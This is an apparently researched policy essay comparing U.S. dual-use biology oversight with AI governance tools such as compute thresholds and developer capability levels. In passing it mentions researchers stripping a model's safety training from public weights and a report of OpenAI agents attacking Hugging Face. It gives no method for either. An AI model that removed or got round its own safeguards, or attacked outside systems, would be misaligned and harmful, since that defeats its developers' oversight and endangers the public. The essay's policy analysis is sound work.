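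The NSABB faced a milder version of this difficulty. It observed that work on better carriers for gene therapy could also help someone spread a harmful agent, and that research on agricultural sprayers might need review for similar reasons. It attributed the difficulty partly to "issues of scale and intent". Still, a biologist can see how a sprayer could be used in an attack, whereas a more efficient training method has thousands of possible uses, most of them harmless, such as better spam filters.

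Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* notes that arms control has long dealt with the misuse of ordinary household items, and describes AI as a "system enabler" that people can easily apply to civilian or military technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles common chemicals largely by restricting the purposes for which anyone may make or keep them. This approach doesn't help a reviewer much, because she can ask authors about their purposes but knows nothing about their readers' purposes.

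### A general-purpose language model

If directness were the whole test, every capable chatbot would be of concern, because people can misuse a general-purpose language model as it stands. They can type a request for fake reviews, phishing emails or propaganda, and they need no special skill or equipment.

Reviewers therefore have to rely almost entirely on severity, which depends on what the particular model can do. Developers can partly measure this once the model exists, but predicting it before training is harder because they often discover abilities they had not planned. A reviewer might be asked at the outset whether the project could "reasonably" produce a model that helps with a serious attack. They might answer that the likelihood is not trivial, but they would then have to give the same answer for every large training run.

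The people who best understand how a model will improve usually don't know what a would-be poisoner finds difficult. A panel of machine learning researchers could underestimate the danger because they don't know which advice matters, or overestimate it because a fluent answer looks more useful than it is.

Novelty is a poor guide to whether a model could be misused. A model trained on public text may reveal no fact that isn't already in a library, but it can lower the skill a beginner needs by finding the right document, explaining it and pointing out mistakes. A reviewer who checked only for new information would pass such a model, but might not after considering what else a misuser needs. The NSABB's tools cover both new information and these other needs, but its examples come from experiments that produce new knowledge, where the two considerations would seldom lead to different decisions.

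The 2024 phrase about minor modification would matter most for models with public weights. The two doctoral students cheaply removed a model's safety training, and if their method works on other models, any model with public weights can be made to refuse nothing with a small amount of work. A reviewer would then have to judge the weights by what they can do without the safeguards, and a developer's evidence that the released version declines dangerous requests would count for very little.

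The students' paper easily meets the directness test, since anyone with the weights could use it immediately. How much harm it can do depends on the models available. If the best public model can give only vague advice about weapons, stripping its safeguards gains an attacker almost nothing. If a much more capable model appears six months later, the same paper becomes more dangerous without any further work by the students. The phrase "based on current understanding" protects researchers from blame for this, but the paper would already be in circulation.

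Reviewers cannot usefully apply the "directly misapplied" test to a language model as a whole, but they can apply it to a specific ability, such as guiding a novice through a particular kind of attack. Capability thresholds are an attempt to take this narrower approach by specifying such abilities in advance.

### The drug-discovery model turned towards toxicity

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues reported that a small change to their drug-discovery model had a large effect. Their company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used machine learning to propose potential medicines and avoid molecules likely to be toxic. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited the company to discuss how someone might misuse such technology. To prepare, the researchers changed the model to favour toxic molecules and ran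 it on one of their own computers.

In less than six hours, the model had proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' criteria. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic. The researchers did not make any of them. They wrote that the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them, despite years of work in the field.

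Whether this experiment was DURC depends on whether one is judging the list of molecules, the software that produced it or the article about it.

The list is the easiest to judge. It provides new information about substances that are notable mainly because they might kill people. A misuser would still have to find out which predictions were correct, obtain the ingredients, make the substance without being poisoned and find a way to use it. Those are serious obstacles, but a skilled chemist could attempt them with existing knowledge, which is how the NSABB understood directness. Because the potential harm is also severe, a reviewer could reasonably want to keep the list private.

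The choice of wording probably reverses the answer for the software. In its ordinary form it avoided poisons, so nobody could misapply it "directly" in the usual sense. But the change took so little effort that it must count as a minor modification. The same argument would apply to many similar tools. A model has to predict toxicity in some way to avoid toxic molecules, so the feature that makes it safer for patients is also useful to someone who wants to misuse it. Under the 2024 wording, a conscientious reviewer might have to flag a large part of computational drug discovery.

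The article was meant as a warning, and it described the experiment without listing the new molecules. Readers still learn that the misuse is possible and surprisingly easy, much as other virologists learned from the announcement in Malta what Fouchier had achieved. This could encourage the wrong person. But people who build such models would probably have seen how to do it as soon as the question came up, and officials and other companies learned about a danger they had overlooked. On balance, the article does not look like research of concern.

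The 2012 and 2014 policies, which were in force at the time, would not have covered any of this. They applied only to work with listed agents and toxins, and the researchers had used only computers.

The case also exposes a weakness in the "reasonably anticipated" standard. The experts had not anticipated the possibility until somebody raised it, although they could then confirm it in an afternoon. A standard based on what experts expect is therefore sound only if someone asks them.

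### A model built to design biological sequences

The 2024 U.S. policy came closest to applying a directness test to machine learning. Its voluntary guidance encouraged institutions to oversee computational research that could lead to models "directly enabling the design" of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, or of a novel biological agent or toxin. An institution would weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results and datasets. The guidance applied regardless of how the research was funded.

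"Directly" means something different in this passage. The model has to lead directly to a *design*, which may still be far from causing harm. Someone has to turn the design into physical material, get it to work and test it, all of which takes a laboratory and considerable skill. The design is a sensible place to draw the line, because the model's developers can't influence the work that comes after it.

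The test is easiest to apply to models built for a specific purpose. A model trained to predict which changes would help a virus spread between people produces dangerous designs as its ordinary output, without any modification. There is little to review if a model was trained to improve an enzyme for washing powder and performs badly on everything else. The test is harder to apply to broad models that have learned from sequences across many forms of life. A medical researcher might use one to design an antibody, and somebody else might try it on a toxin. Whether the model directly enables the second use depends on what data it was trained on, how well it performs on that kind of sequence and how much further training it would need. Reviewers can investigate these questions by testing the model, which makes it easier to assess than a training method. But the tests might produce dangerous designs,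 so reviewers would need to take precautions.

The 2026 policy moves the decision later. It applies once somebody proposes to make or modify an agent based on a computer's design and the result would fall within the definition of dangerous or potential gain-of-function research. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even when used to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The U.S. government also plans to create an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

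If a university team publishes a model for designing viral proteins, and a second team wants federal money to build one of the designs, the second team would need to have its proposal checked and might not get the money. The first team could ordinarily publish its model without falling under the ban. This arrangement is efficient for legitimate researchers because it puts the check where the physical danger begins. It offers much less protection against misuse, because someone who intended to cause an outbreak could download the model without applying for a grant.

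### Applying the test early

In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) discusses the difficulty of applying dual-use frameworks to AI, particularly language models. He argues that because AI is so hard to govern, measures against misuse should start early in the research process. He emphasises self-governance by scientists, supported by checklists and pre-registration (recording a study's plan before carrying it out). He also wants research ethics committees to evaluate misuse through a process adapted to AI, and draws a parallel with medical ethics committees.

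The drug-discovery case supports his view of checklists. The researchers already had the expertise to see the danger but needed an invitation to think about it, which a short form could have given them years earlier. Pre-registration might also help by giving reviewers a record of what researchers expected before they had a finished result to defend.

The directness test requires details that many machine learning projects lack at the start. Reviewers of a finished attack paper can see how many steps remain before misuse and try them out. Reviewers of a plan to "improve the efficiency of training" can say almost nothing about misuse, and reviewers of a plan to train a language model can list so many misuses that the list is uninformative. A biologist's plan usually names the organism and the intended change, so experts have something specific on which to base their expectations.

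This suggests that early and late reviewers should look for different things. Early reviewers can realistically pick out projects with a recognisably dangerous target, such as a model of how viruses spread or a method for defeating safeguards. For other projects, they can do little more than ask the researchers to reassess the risks once they have results. The medical parallel is also limited, because a medical ethics committee mainly protects the people who take part in a study, and it can find out who they are and what will happen to them. The possible victims of a misused model, and the person who would harm them, are not part of the study.

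### The case against a narrow test, and the reply

A more basic objection is that a general method is never "directly" misapplied, since someone always has to build a system with it first. Yet much of what AI systems can do comes from general methods. Better training methods, more efficient use of computing power and better model designs have made every specific ability stronger and cheaper to develop, including the dangerous ones. A reviewer who applied the test faithfully would stop a paper about one harmful technique but pass the papers on general methods that made the technique worth using.

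Papers can have a large combined effect even when no single one matters much. If ten papers each reduce the cost of training by 20%, together they reduce it to about 11% of what it was (0.8¹⁰). A dangerous model that used to cost $10 million would then cost about $1.1 million, which many more people can afford. Yet each reviewer would have seen only one modest improvement, and would have been right to conclude that nobody could directly misapply it. Biology's definition doesn't account for this accumulation, because reviewers apply it to one project at a time.

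Defenders of the "directly misapplied" test reply that it is deliberately narrow and that review would collapse otherwise. Dual-use research, loosely defined, would be an even larger category in machine learning than in biology. Researchers who develop methods are usually trying to make models more capable, so a test based on contribution to capability would cover most of the good papers at any conference and be hardest on the best ones. Reviewers with thousands of such papers to assess would either approve them with little scrutiny or delay the whole field. Either way, they would have less time for the few papers that an attacker could use immediately.

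Reviewers would also have few precautions to recommend for general-purpose results. For an attack paper, they can suggest leaving out the code or warning the affected developer before publication. A more efficient training method can't be made safer by removing a dangerous detail, because the method is the whole contribution. Reviewers could recommend only delay or secrecy, which would affect hospitals and safety researchers as much as would-be attackers.

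This last point isn't quite decisive, because AI companies routinely keep general methods private to stay ahead of competitors, so such secrecy is possible. It works for them because they own the method and benefit from keeping it private. But a university researcher's career depends on publishing, and another group may well publish something similar within months.

For reviewing papers, the reply seems the stronger argument. A narrow test gives reviewers a small number of cases and something useful to do about them. But its defenders have to accept that reviewing papers this way would do almost nothing to slow the growth of general capability. Anyone who thinks that growth is the main danger needs a rule that applies to trained models or to the computing power behind them. Others have proposed rewriting the DURC criteria for generative AI instead, though anyone writing a new definition would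 face the same choice about how much to include.

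## Agent lists, capability categories and compute thresholds

Applying any definition of DURC takes expert judgement, and no university can convene experts to review every experiment its staff propose. The policies therefore needed a simpler way to pick out projects for close review. From 2012 the government mostly used a list of dangerous organisms and toxins. Lawmakers who wanted a similar filter for AI chose the amount of computation used to train a model, while the companies that build the largest models test what each one can do.

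### How the agent list narrowed review

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) set up regular review of research with "certain high-consequence pathogens and toxins", partly to gather information for a later update. The *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014) applied the same scope to universities. It lists all 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus, both smallpox viruses, highly pathogenic bird flu, foot-and-mouth disease virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax.

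Under the 2014 policy, a researcher who worked with any of the 15 listed agents and toxins had to tell her university's review entity, even if her experiment looked harmless. The entity then considered whether the work would produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful, easier to transmit or resistant to treatment. The members had to decide whether the project was DURC only if they expected one of these effects. The first step relied on a fact that anyone could check, and it ruled out most biologists' work. The second step required a scientific prediction, and the third required a judgement about misuse.

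It was easy to check whether research involved a listed agent. All 15 agents were already subject to the select-agent rules on possession, so a university generally knew which of its laboratories held them. A department that studied only yeast or fruit flies could quickly tell that it had nothing to report, and two universities were unlikely to disagree about whether a freezer contained Ebola virus.

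When the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy consulted on this scope in 2013, 11 of the 18 comments on expansion favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one, according to its *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014). Eight warned that a wider scope would hamper research. But one institution that already reviewed all its recombinant DNA work and all work at its second-highest containment level expected no extra burden. Another respondent proposed dropping the agent list and reviewing any research that involved one of the seven effects, which is close to what the government did in 2026. Officials kept the list in 2014 because institutional review would be new to many universities.

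### What the list missed

The 15 agents included no coronavirus, although SARS had killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003. (The 2014 funding pause and the pandemic framework that followed it separately covered some coronavirus research.) The policy also covered only work that directly used a listed agent, and officials had exempted some weakened forms. It did not require review of research that studied a gene from a listed agent in a harmless microbe or modelled the agent on a computer.

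These gaps were deliberate, and the government warned institutions that research outside the list might also be DURC. Universities could review such work voluntarily, without federal oversight of their decisions, so the least familiar cases were reviewed only where an institution chose to take on the extra work.

Novel organisms are harder to cover with any list. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, point out that biotechnology increasingly uses parts of organisms to confer new traits, so the name of the starting organism reveals less and less about the result. They also worry that a list can make people feel safer than they are and less inclined to watch for new dangers. They would still use lists to control access to whole organisms. That seems sensible, since a customs officer needs to know only what is in the parcel.

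### The longer lists of 2024

In 2024 the U.S. government replaced the list of 15 agents and toxins with a scope defined largely by rules, so a new pathogen could be covered without an amendment to the policy. Category 1 included every select agent, every pathogen in the highest of NIH's four risk groups and most of those in the group below, with exceptions such as HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium. A human pathogen with no risk group was included if official guidance recommended one of the two highest levels of laboratory containment. If there was no guidance either, as with a newly discovered virus, the institution had to determine the right level itself.

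The list of outcomes grew from seven to nine, mostly because officials split old entries in two. For example, resisting treatment and escaping detection had been a single effect and became separate outcomes. Officials also added some new outcomes, such as producing a novel toxin or making a harmless microbe virulent, though a Category 1 project still had to involve a listed agent.

Category 2 did not use a list of agents. It covered work on any pathogen that had pandemic potential, or that researchers could reasonably expect to acquire it, if the work would enhance certain dangerous traits or revive an extinct pathogen of this kind. The 2024 policy thus combined a quick check for ordinary DURC with a broader check for research that could do the most damage.

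### Dropping the list in 2026

The U.S. government describes its 2026 policy as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, a summary for the biology federation FASEB, also describes the earlier frameworks as built around a limited list of pathogens. This description is fair for DURC but less so for the pandemic rules, which since 2017 had considered the pathogen that would result from the research.

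The seven outcomes in the new policy are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2014 policy, and in the same order, but they now apply to any biological agent. The outcome about defeating immunity no longer exempts work with a clinical or agricultural justification, and the one about recreating extinct agents is no longer limited to those on the list. A footnote adds "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which immune systems might not recognise. Nobody has made one, so a list of known pathogens would have been unlikely to include them.

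"Any biological agent" includes any microorganism that can harm a person, animal, plant or "other living organism", or spoil food. It therefore covers phages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. A researcher who wants a phage to attack more strains of a bacterium that infects hospital patients hopes to alter the phage's host range, which is one of the seven outcomes. Her project falls outside the definition only because it is very unlikely to have significant negative consequences for society. That is surely the right conclusion, but the old list would not have required her to make this judgement.

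Many other biologists will now have to go through similar reasoning. Mondaq's legal summary, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, notes that institutions will have to evaluate all their proposed and ongoing life sciences research, including work that nobody considers risky. Most of these evaluations should be short, but there will be many of them, and the people doing them may become careless when the answer is almost always an obvious "no".

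ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, supports strong oversight of pathogen research but objects that the new rules combine broad definitions with high penalties. It fears the ban will stop work the country needs to prepare for outbreaks, including some that scientists have carried out under existing safety guidance. It also finds it unclear how dangerous gain-of-function research differs from "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, would rather the government invested in safe facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease.

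ASM's complaint about ambiguity is a good one, although ASM has an interest in narrow rules because it represents many of the people whose work is at stake. The policy gives no figure or example to distinguish a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome from one that "could potentially" happen, so two careful committees could easily judge the same experiment differently.

Supporters of the change think the uncertainty is worth it. Wain-Hobson welcomes case-by-case oversight of the grey areas because no number of lists could cover everything biology might produce. He is right about that, but the government could still have kept a list to quickly identify some of the work that needs review, while making clear that other work might need it too. Official guidance could still do something similar by giving examples of research that plainly does or doesn't need review. The Pandora Report (2026), a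 biodefence newsletter, referred on 25 September to community feedback on new implementation guidance, so agencies may already have supplied some of the missing detail.

### Counting training operations

The closest thing to an agent list in AI law is a compute threshold, which is measured in training operations. A training operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, that a computer performs while training a model. The threshold refers to the total number of operations over the whole of training, not the number per second.

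Developers can estimate this total from two numbers, using a rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of training operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (the small pieces that developers divide the training data into). For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, bringing the total to six operations per parameter per token. The estimate is rougher for some designs. For example, if a model uses only part of its network for each token, N should include only the parameters in use.

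Governments have drawn the line in different places:

| Rule | Threshold | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 US executive order, general models | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 2023 US executive order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models presumed to pose "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force |
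| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The American order required companies to report models above its thresholds to the Commerce Department. Its threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general threshold, presumably because such a model can be dangerous at a much smaller size than a chatbot. Neither state law has a separate biological threshold. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the 10²⁵ threshold if it judges the model to be comparably capable.

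Compute thresholds have the main advantages of an agent list. A developer chooses a model's size and the amount of data before training it, so she can usually tell in advance which rules will apply. Checking requires only simple arithmetic and a few records. The EU relies on this predictability when it requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, even if they have not finished training it.

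An agent list names pathogens and toxins that are dangerous in themselves, while a compute threshold uses the number of training operations as a proxy for a model's capability. Anthrax will be about as deadly next year as it is now, but a model trained with 10²⁶ operations next year will probably be more capable than one trained with the same number today, because researchers keep finding better ways to use compute.

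### Evo 2 and a much smaller model

Evo 2 is a model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released with several partners in February 2025. Its developers trained it on genomes from across the tree of life, and researchers can use it to predict the effects of genetic changes or to propose new sequences. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and its training covered about 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. That gives:

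C ≈ 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

Evo 2's training compute is about 22 times the threshold for biological models in the revoked American order, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about a forty-fifth of California's. Had the order survived a few weeks longer, Evo 2 would have been an obvious candidate for reporting, although the order was addressed to companies and might not have bound a non-profit institute. In Europe, the model would fall outside the strictest rules both because it is below the compute threshold and because, as Pannu and colleagues note, the AI Act excludes models used exclusively for scientific research.

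The developers also released a version with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 1.01 × 10²³, so close to the old threshold that rounding the number of parameters could decide which side the model falls on. No one would expect a model just above the line to be noticeably more dangerous than one just below it. Agent lists also have arbitrary boundaries, but a virus stays on the list however little of it a biologist uses, whereas a developer can get under a compute threshold by training a model slightly less.

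Training the larger model on another 100 million letters of DNA would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one part in 90,000 of the original amount. The additional data might change what the model does well, but it would make no practical difference to whether the model crosses any compute threshold.

The drug-discovery model that Urbina and colleagues ran on one of their own computers is at the other extreme. A good consumer graphics card can perform perhaps 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a month at full speed would total about 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly 400 times less than the lowest threshold in the table. That threshold would not have applied anyway, since the model worked with small molecules rather than biological sequences. The 2023 order's only threshold for a model of this kind was 10²⁶ operations.

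A regulator could lower the threshold enough to cover such a model, but the threshold would then also cover student projects, spam filters and much ordinary science. The drug-discovery model was worrying because of its subject. An agent list takes some account of subject because it names dangerous things. The 10²³ threshold did too, but only by singling out biological sequence data, and it did not distinguish a model of crop genetics from a model of how viruses spread.

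### Sorting models by what they can do

Pannu and colleagues would deal with this by asking developers to test biological models for specific dangerous abilities. They start from the outcomes in the 2024 policy and describe, for each one, what an AI model might do to help bring it about. Some of their examples, in simplified form, are:

| Outcome in the laboratory | Corresponding ability in an AI model |
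|---|---|
| A pathogen spreads more easily | Designing changes that increase transmission |
| A toxin becomes stronger, or a new one appears | Designing toxic molecules or proteins |
| A pathogen infects new hosts | Designing changes to the range of hosts |
| Tests fail to detect an agent | Designing sequences that tests or screening would miss |
| Existing immunity stops working | Designing pathogens that escape it |
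| Someone makes or obtains a pandemic pathogen | Helping with laboratory work or with evading controls |

They want the tests to cover these abilities whatever the pathogen. By their count, only one ability on the full list, designing viral variants that escape immunity, had been fully achieved and validated by the time they published in May 2025. This ability also has a medical use, because viruses that carry gene therapies work better if the patient's immune system doesn't attack them. Other scientists had used computers to explore the design of more toxic molecules.

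Testing for everything on this long list would be a lot of work, so Pannu and colleagues would begin with anything that could help cause a pandemic. They reason that a toxin can harm only the people it reaches, while a transmissible pathogen can keep spreading. This order is defensible, but it gives the drug-discovery model a relatively low priority.

Finding out whether a model has one of these abilities is much harder than counting operations. Evaluators can give a chatbot written questions, but a model that only reads and writes DNA needs a different test. The Evo 2 developers adapted ProteinGym, an existing benchmark of how well models predict the effects of mutations. A good score still doesn't show that a new design would work. Somebody would have to make the design in a laboratory to be sure, which might create the hazard the test was supposed to prevent. Pannu and colleagues report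 that the US government asked for "peaceful proxy" tests for this reason. These would measure a related but harmless ability, and their value depends on how closely that ability correlates with the dangerous one.

In May 2025, Pannu and colleagues knew of no published outside assessment of the biosecurity risks of any model trained on biological sequences or structures. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of such models, had signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate the models before release. The commitment did not specify which abilities were dangerous or how to test for them.

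### The levels that developers use

The largest AI companies have their own capability thresholds. OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical when Pannu and colleagues described its system, but its revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 kept only High and Critical. For biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human involvement. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and requires them during development as well for a Critical one.

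OpenAI has comparable levels for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI may soon change the definitions, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the company concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that mean harm, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. An outsider with the same test results might have judged differently, because "significantly"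 is no more precise than the wording of the biology policies.

A numerical threshold may not show whether a model is dangerous. Pannu and colleagues describe an earlier Anthropic threshold based on a 25% gain in accuracy on a set of questions relevant to bioweapons, compared with using Google alone. The company had not disclosed the questions, so nobody outside could tell whether a model that reached the threshold had learned anything an attacker needs. Companies keep such material private because it could be an information hazard. Pannu and colleagues suggest that governments build a secure way for developers to share it with one another and with officials.

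OpenAI and Anthropic classify trained models, sometimes unfinished ones, after testing them. The 2014 agent list classified a project before anyone did the experiment, by what would be in the laboratory. A university can tell a virologist not to begin, but a capability test needs a model that already exists. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can still decide not to release them after the test, but if a university group has been posting versions online as it goes, the test may come too late to prevent anything.

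### Classifying a paper that describes a method

A machine learning paper often has no finished model to classify. A method that halves the compute needed for training, for example, has no parameters or tokens to count and no abilities to test, but it could make compute thresholds less effective. A model that once took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train would now take 7.5 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold of 10²⁶. A regulator might respond by lowering the threshold, but would first have to learn how widely the method works.

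Papers also tend to report experiments on small models, because academic groups can't afford large ones. A method for removing safety training might first be tested on a model that falls below every threshold and can't provide useful information about weapons. If the method works equally well on a far more capable model, the small experiment makes it look less dangerous than it is. Biologists have a similar problem when they test a technique on a weakened strain, and the 2014 policy didn't cover many of those strains.

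Compute thresholds would barely apply to the two doctoral students who removed a model's safeguards, because their additional training took a tiny fraction of the compute the original developer had used. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Capability levels don't help much more. The altered model is no better at biology or hacking than before, so it belongs at the same level, but the safeguards that made its release acceptable are gone. Neither system requires anyone to find out which other models the students' method works on.

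Pannu and colleagues' list comes closer to covering research methods. It includes model abilities, but also rapid laboratory techniques for measuring traits such as how easily a pathogen spreads, because the results could become training data. They note that laboratories can also develop these techniques without AI. A paper about such a technique might not include a model, but a reviewer could still recognise the technique from its description, even at the proposal stage.

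A committee could use the rest of the list in the same way, asking whether the researchers are trying to give a model one of the listed abilities instead of waiting to test it, much as the 2014 policy covered work that "aims to produce" a listed effect. This would take little effort, but it would miss abilities that nobody intended. It would also cover many safety researchers' work, since a team that wants to measure a dangerous ability sometimes has to draw it out of a model first.

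## Researchers flagging their own work, and how well that has worked

An agent list or a compute threshold is useful only if somebody checks each project against it. In American biology, the lead researcher has usually done this, in a step officials call self-identification. If she decides that her project is out of scope, her university's review entity may never discuss it.

### Why the researcher goes first

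Under the 2014, 2024 and 2026 policies, review starts with the researcher. Under the 2012 policy and the 2017 framework, the funding agency made the first decision, but its staff could judge only the experiments that researchers had described. They worked largely from proposals, and Patterson (2012), in *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a presentation by an NIH official, suggested that they also check researchers' annual progress reports.

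The main argument for self-identification is that the researcher knows the work best. In the 2014 Federal Register notice, officials justified local oversight by saying that institutions are the most familiar with research in their own facilities. The same reasoning favours the researcher over her institution, because she knows which strain she will use, what she suspects from her pilot experiments and which ideas she left out of the proposal.

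Researchers who flag their own work can notice risks that emerge only during an experiment. In 2001, Australian scientists reported that a mousepox virus they had altered could unexpectedly overcome immunity in mice. A committee reading their plans might well have missed this possibility, but the scientists saw the result in the laboratory. Self-identification also reduces the need for outside screening, which would take a great many expert staff at a large university with hundreds of research groups.

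### Why her answer may be wrong

A researcher usually has an interest in answering "no" when asked whether her work needs review. Under the 2014 policy, a "yes" could lead to a committee review and a mitigation plan. Under the 2026 policy, it can send the project to the new independent review body, which should take no more than 90 days where practicable, and the project may lose any chance of federal funding. This can affect even an honest researcher's judgement, because when it is unclear whether an experiment meets the criteria, it is easier to believe the answer that lets the work begin. *The dual use of research ethics committees* argues on broader grounds that professional self-governance is not enough to preserve biosecurity.

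Many researchers have also had little reason to think about misuse. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) says that dual use was largely ignored until the row over the H5N1 papers. Still, some scientists do restrain themselves without being told to. In a survey of life scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science, published by the association and the National Research Council in 2009, about 15% of the nearly 2,000 respondents said that concern about dual use had led them to act, for example by dropping a project or a collaboration. But most of the people invited did not reply, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

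Vague terms make this worse. Imperiale and Casadevall concluded that the dual-use label had failed to clearly identify which research might need more scrutiny. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found the same problem in the 2017 framework, which required agencies to refer research that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. One expert interviewed for GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) said that some people could take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". The first group would consider an experiment with a 60% chance of producing such a pathogen in scope, but the second would not.

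Staff at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told GAO that clearer criteria would help, while NIH officials considered the criteria well defined. Yet the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH most involved in such research, had written its own guidance telling staff to err on the side of inclusion. GAO took this as a sign that the official wording was not clear enough, which seems right.

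One partial remedy is to ask every researcher about dual-use risks. NIH's *Dual-Use Screening Survey* (2021) is a set of questions for every biological research project registered in the agency's own laboratories, including projects whose leaders would never have thought of the subject. Researchers still have an interest in answering no, but a form like this makes the question harder to overlook.

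### Attestation, certification and audit

The 2026 policy requires a researcher applying for federal money to state in writing, over her signature, whether her project is or might be dangerous gain-of-function research. She must make this determination before she applies, and must consider biological, physical, technological, informational and "epistemic" risks, though the policy does not explain what "epistemic" means. If she thinks the project may qualify, she and her university's review entity initially analyze its risks and benefits before they submit the proposal.

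The researcher's institution must then attest that it has evaluated each proposal and that she answered correctly, and a designated official certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. This is a second check only if somebody at the university examines the science. An official who handles hundreds of applications may have little choice but to trust the researcher, and would then certify any mistake she had made.

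The funding agency reviews the attestations for all proposals it is considering and looks for projects that researchers and institutions should have flagged. The independent review body may also randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, but the policy does not require it to audit any.

The written statement that a project is out of scope is probably the most useful of these additions. Under the 2014 policy, a researcher who had thought carefully and decided that her project was out of scope could leave no record, just like one who had never read the policy. Written statements give auditors something to check, and the threat of losing federal funding gives researchers a reason to take the question seriously.

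The U.S. government also requires institutions to train researchers every year and to keep a record of those who accept the policy. This could help researchers who don't know the policy, but it would do less to clarify vague terms, since an instructor can't explain where "substantial risk" begins if the agencies haven't decided.

### What the published numbers show

The official record is thin. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), NIH officials estimated that between December 2017 and June 2024 the agency supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents and toxins. Many projects ran for several years, so adding the annual figures would count them more than once.

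HHS doesn't publish the more important number, which is how many of these projects were DURC. Under the 2012 policy, agencies had to report to the White House how many projects used a listed agent, how many of those they expected to produce a listed effect and how many met the full definition. They also summarised the risks and the precautions. The agencies therefore had these figures, but the public record doesn't show whether NIH classed two or fifty of its 200 to 300 projects as DURC. Officials at ASPR and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told GAO that, as of December 2024, their agencies had funded no DURC and no research on enhanced pandemic pathogens.

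GAO found HHS's procedures for assessing risk broadly consistent with official biosafety guidance, but did not examine whether agencies had followed them. It recommended that HHS publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the total number of higher-risk projects. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and GAO lists the recommendation as open. As of December 2025, HHS had also not acted on GAO's 2023 recommendation to define "reasonably anticipated".

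There is more detail on the 2017 framework, because HHS describes all four reviewed projects on a web page:

| Year of referral | Project | Outcome according to HHS |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes; funded |
| 2018 | Transmission of bird flu in mammals | Acceptable with changes; funded |
| 2019 | Part of a network of flu research centres | Enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed; NIAID funded only the rest |
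| 2024 | Details not public | Enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed; NIAID funded none of the project |

The two projects referred in 2018 had received their original awards in 2013 and had already been subject to the funding pause in 2014. So in about seven years the framework brought only two new projects to the department's attention, both from NIAID. GAO had also reported that NIH identified 21 projects or awards containing experiments covered by the pause, compared with three referrals under the framework by September 2022.

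NIH did not necessarily miss 18 projects. The pause covered a broader range of experiments on flu and two kinds of coronavirus, whereas the framework covered only experiments involving a pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and exempted surveillance and vaccine work. Some researchers may also have dropped or redesigned their experiments to avoid a review, which would count as a success for the policy. But the department's reviewers could examine only the proposals that agencies sent them, so they could not check how many others should have been sent.

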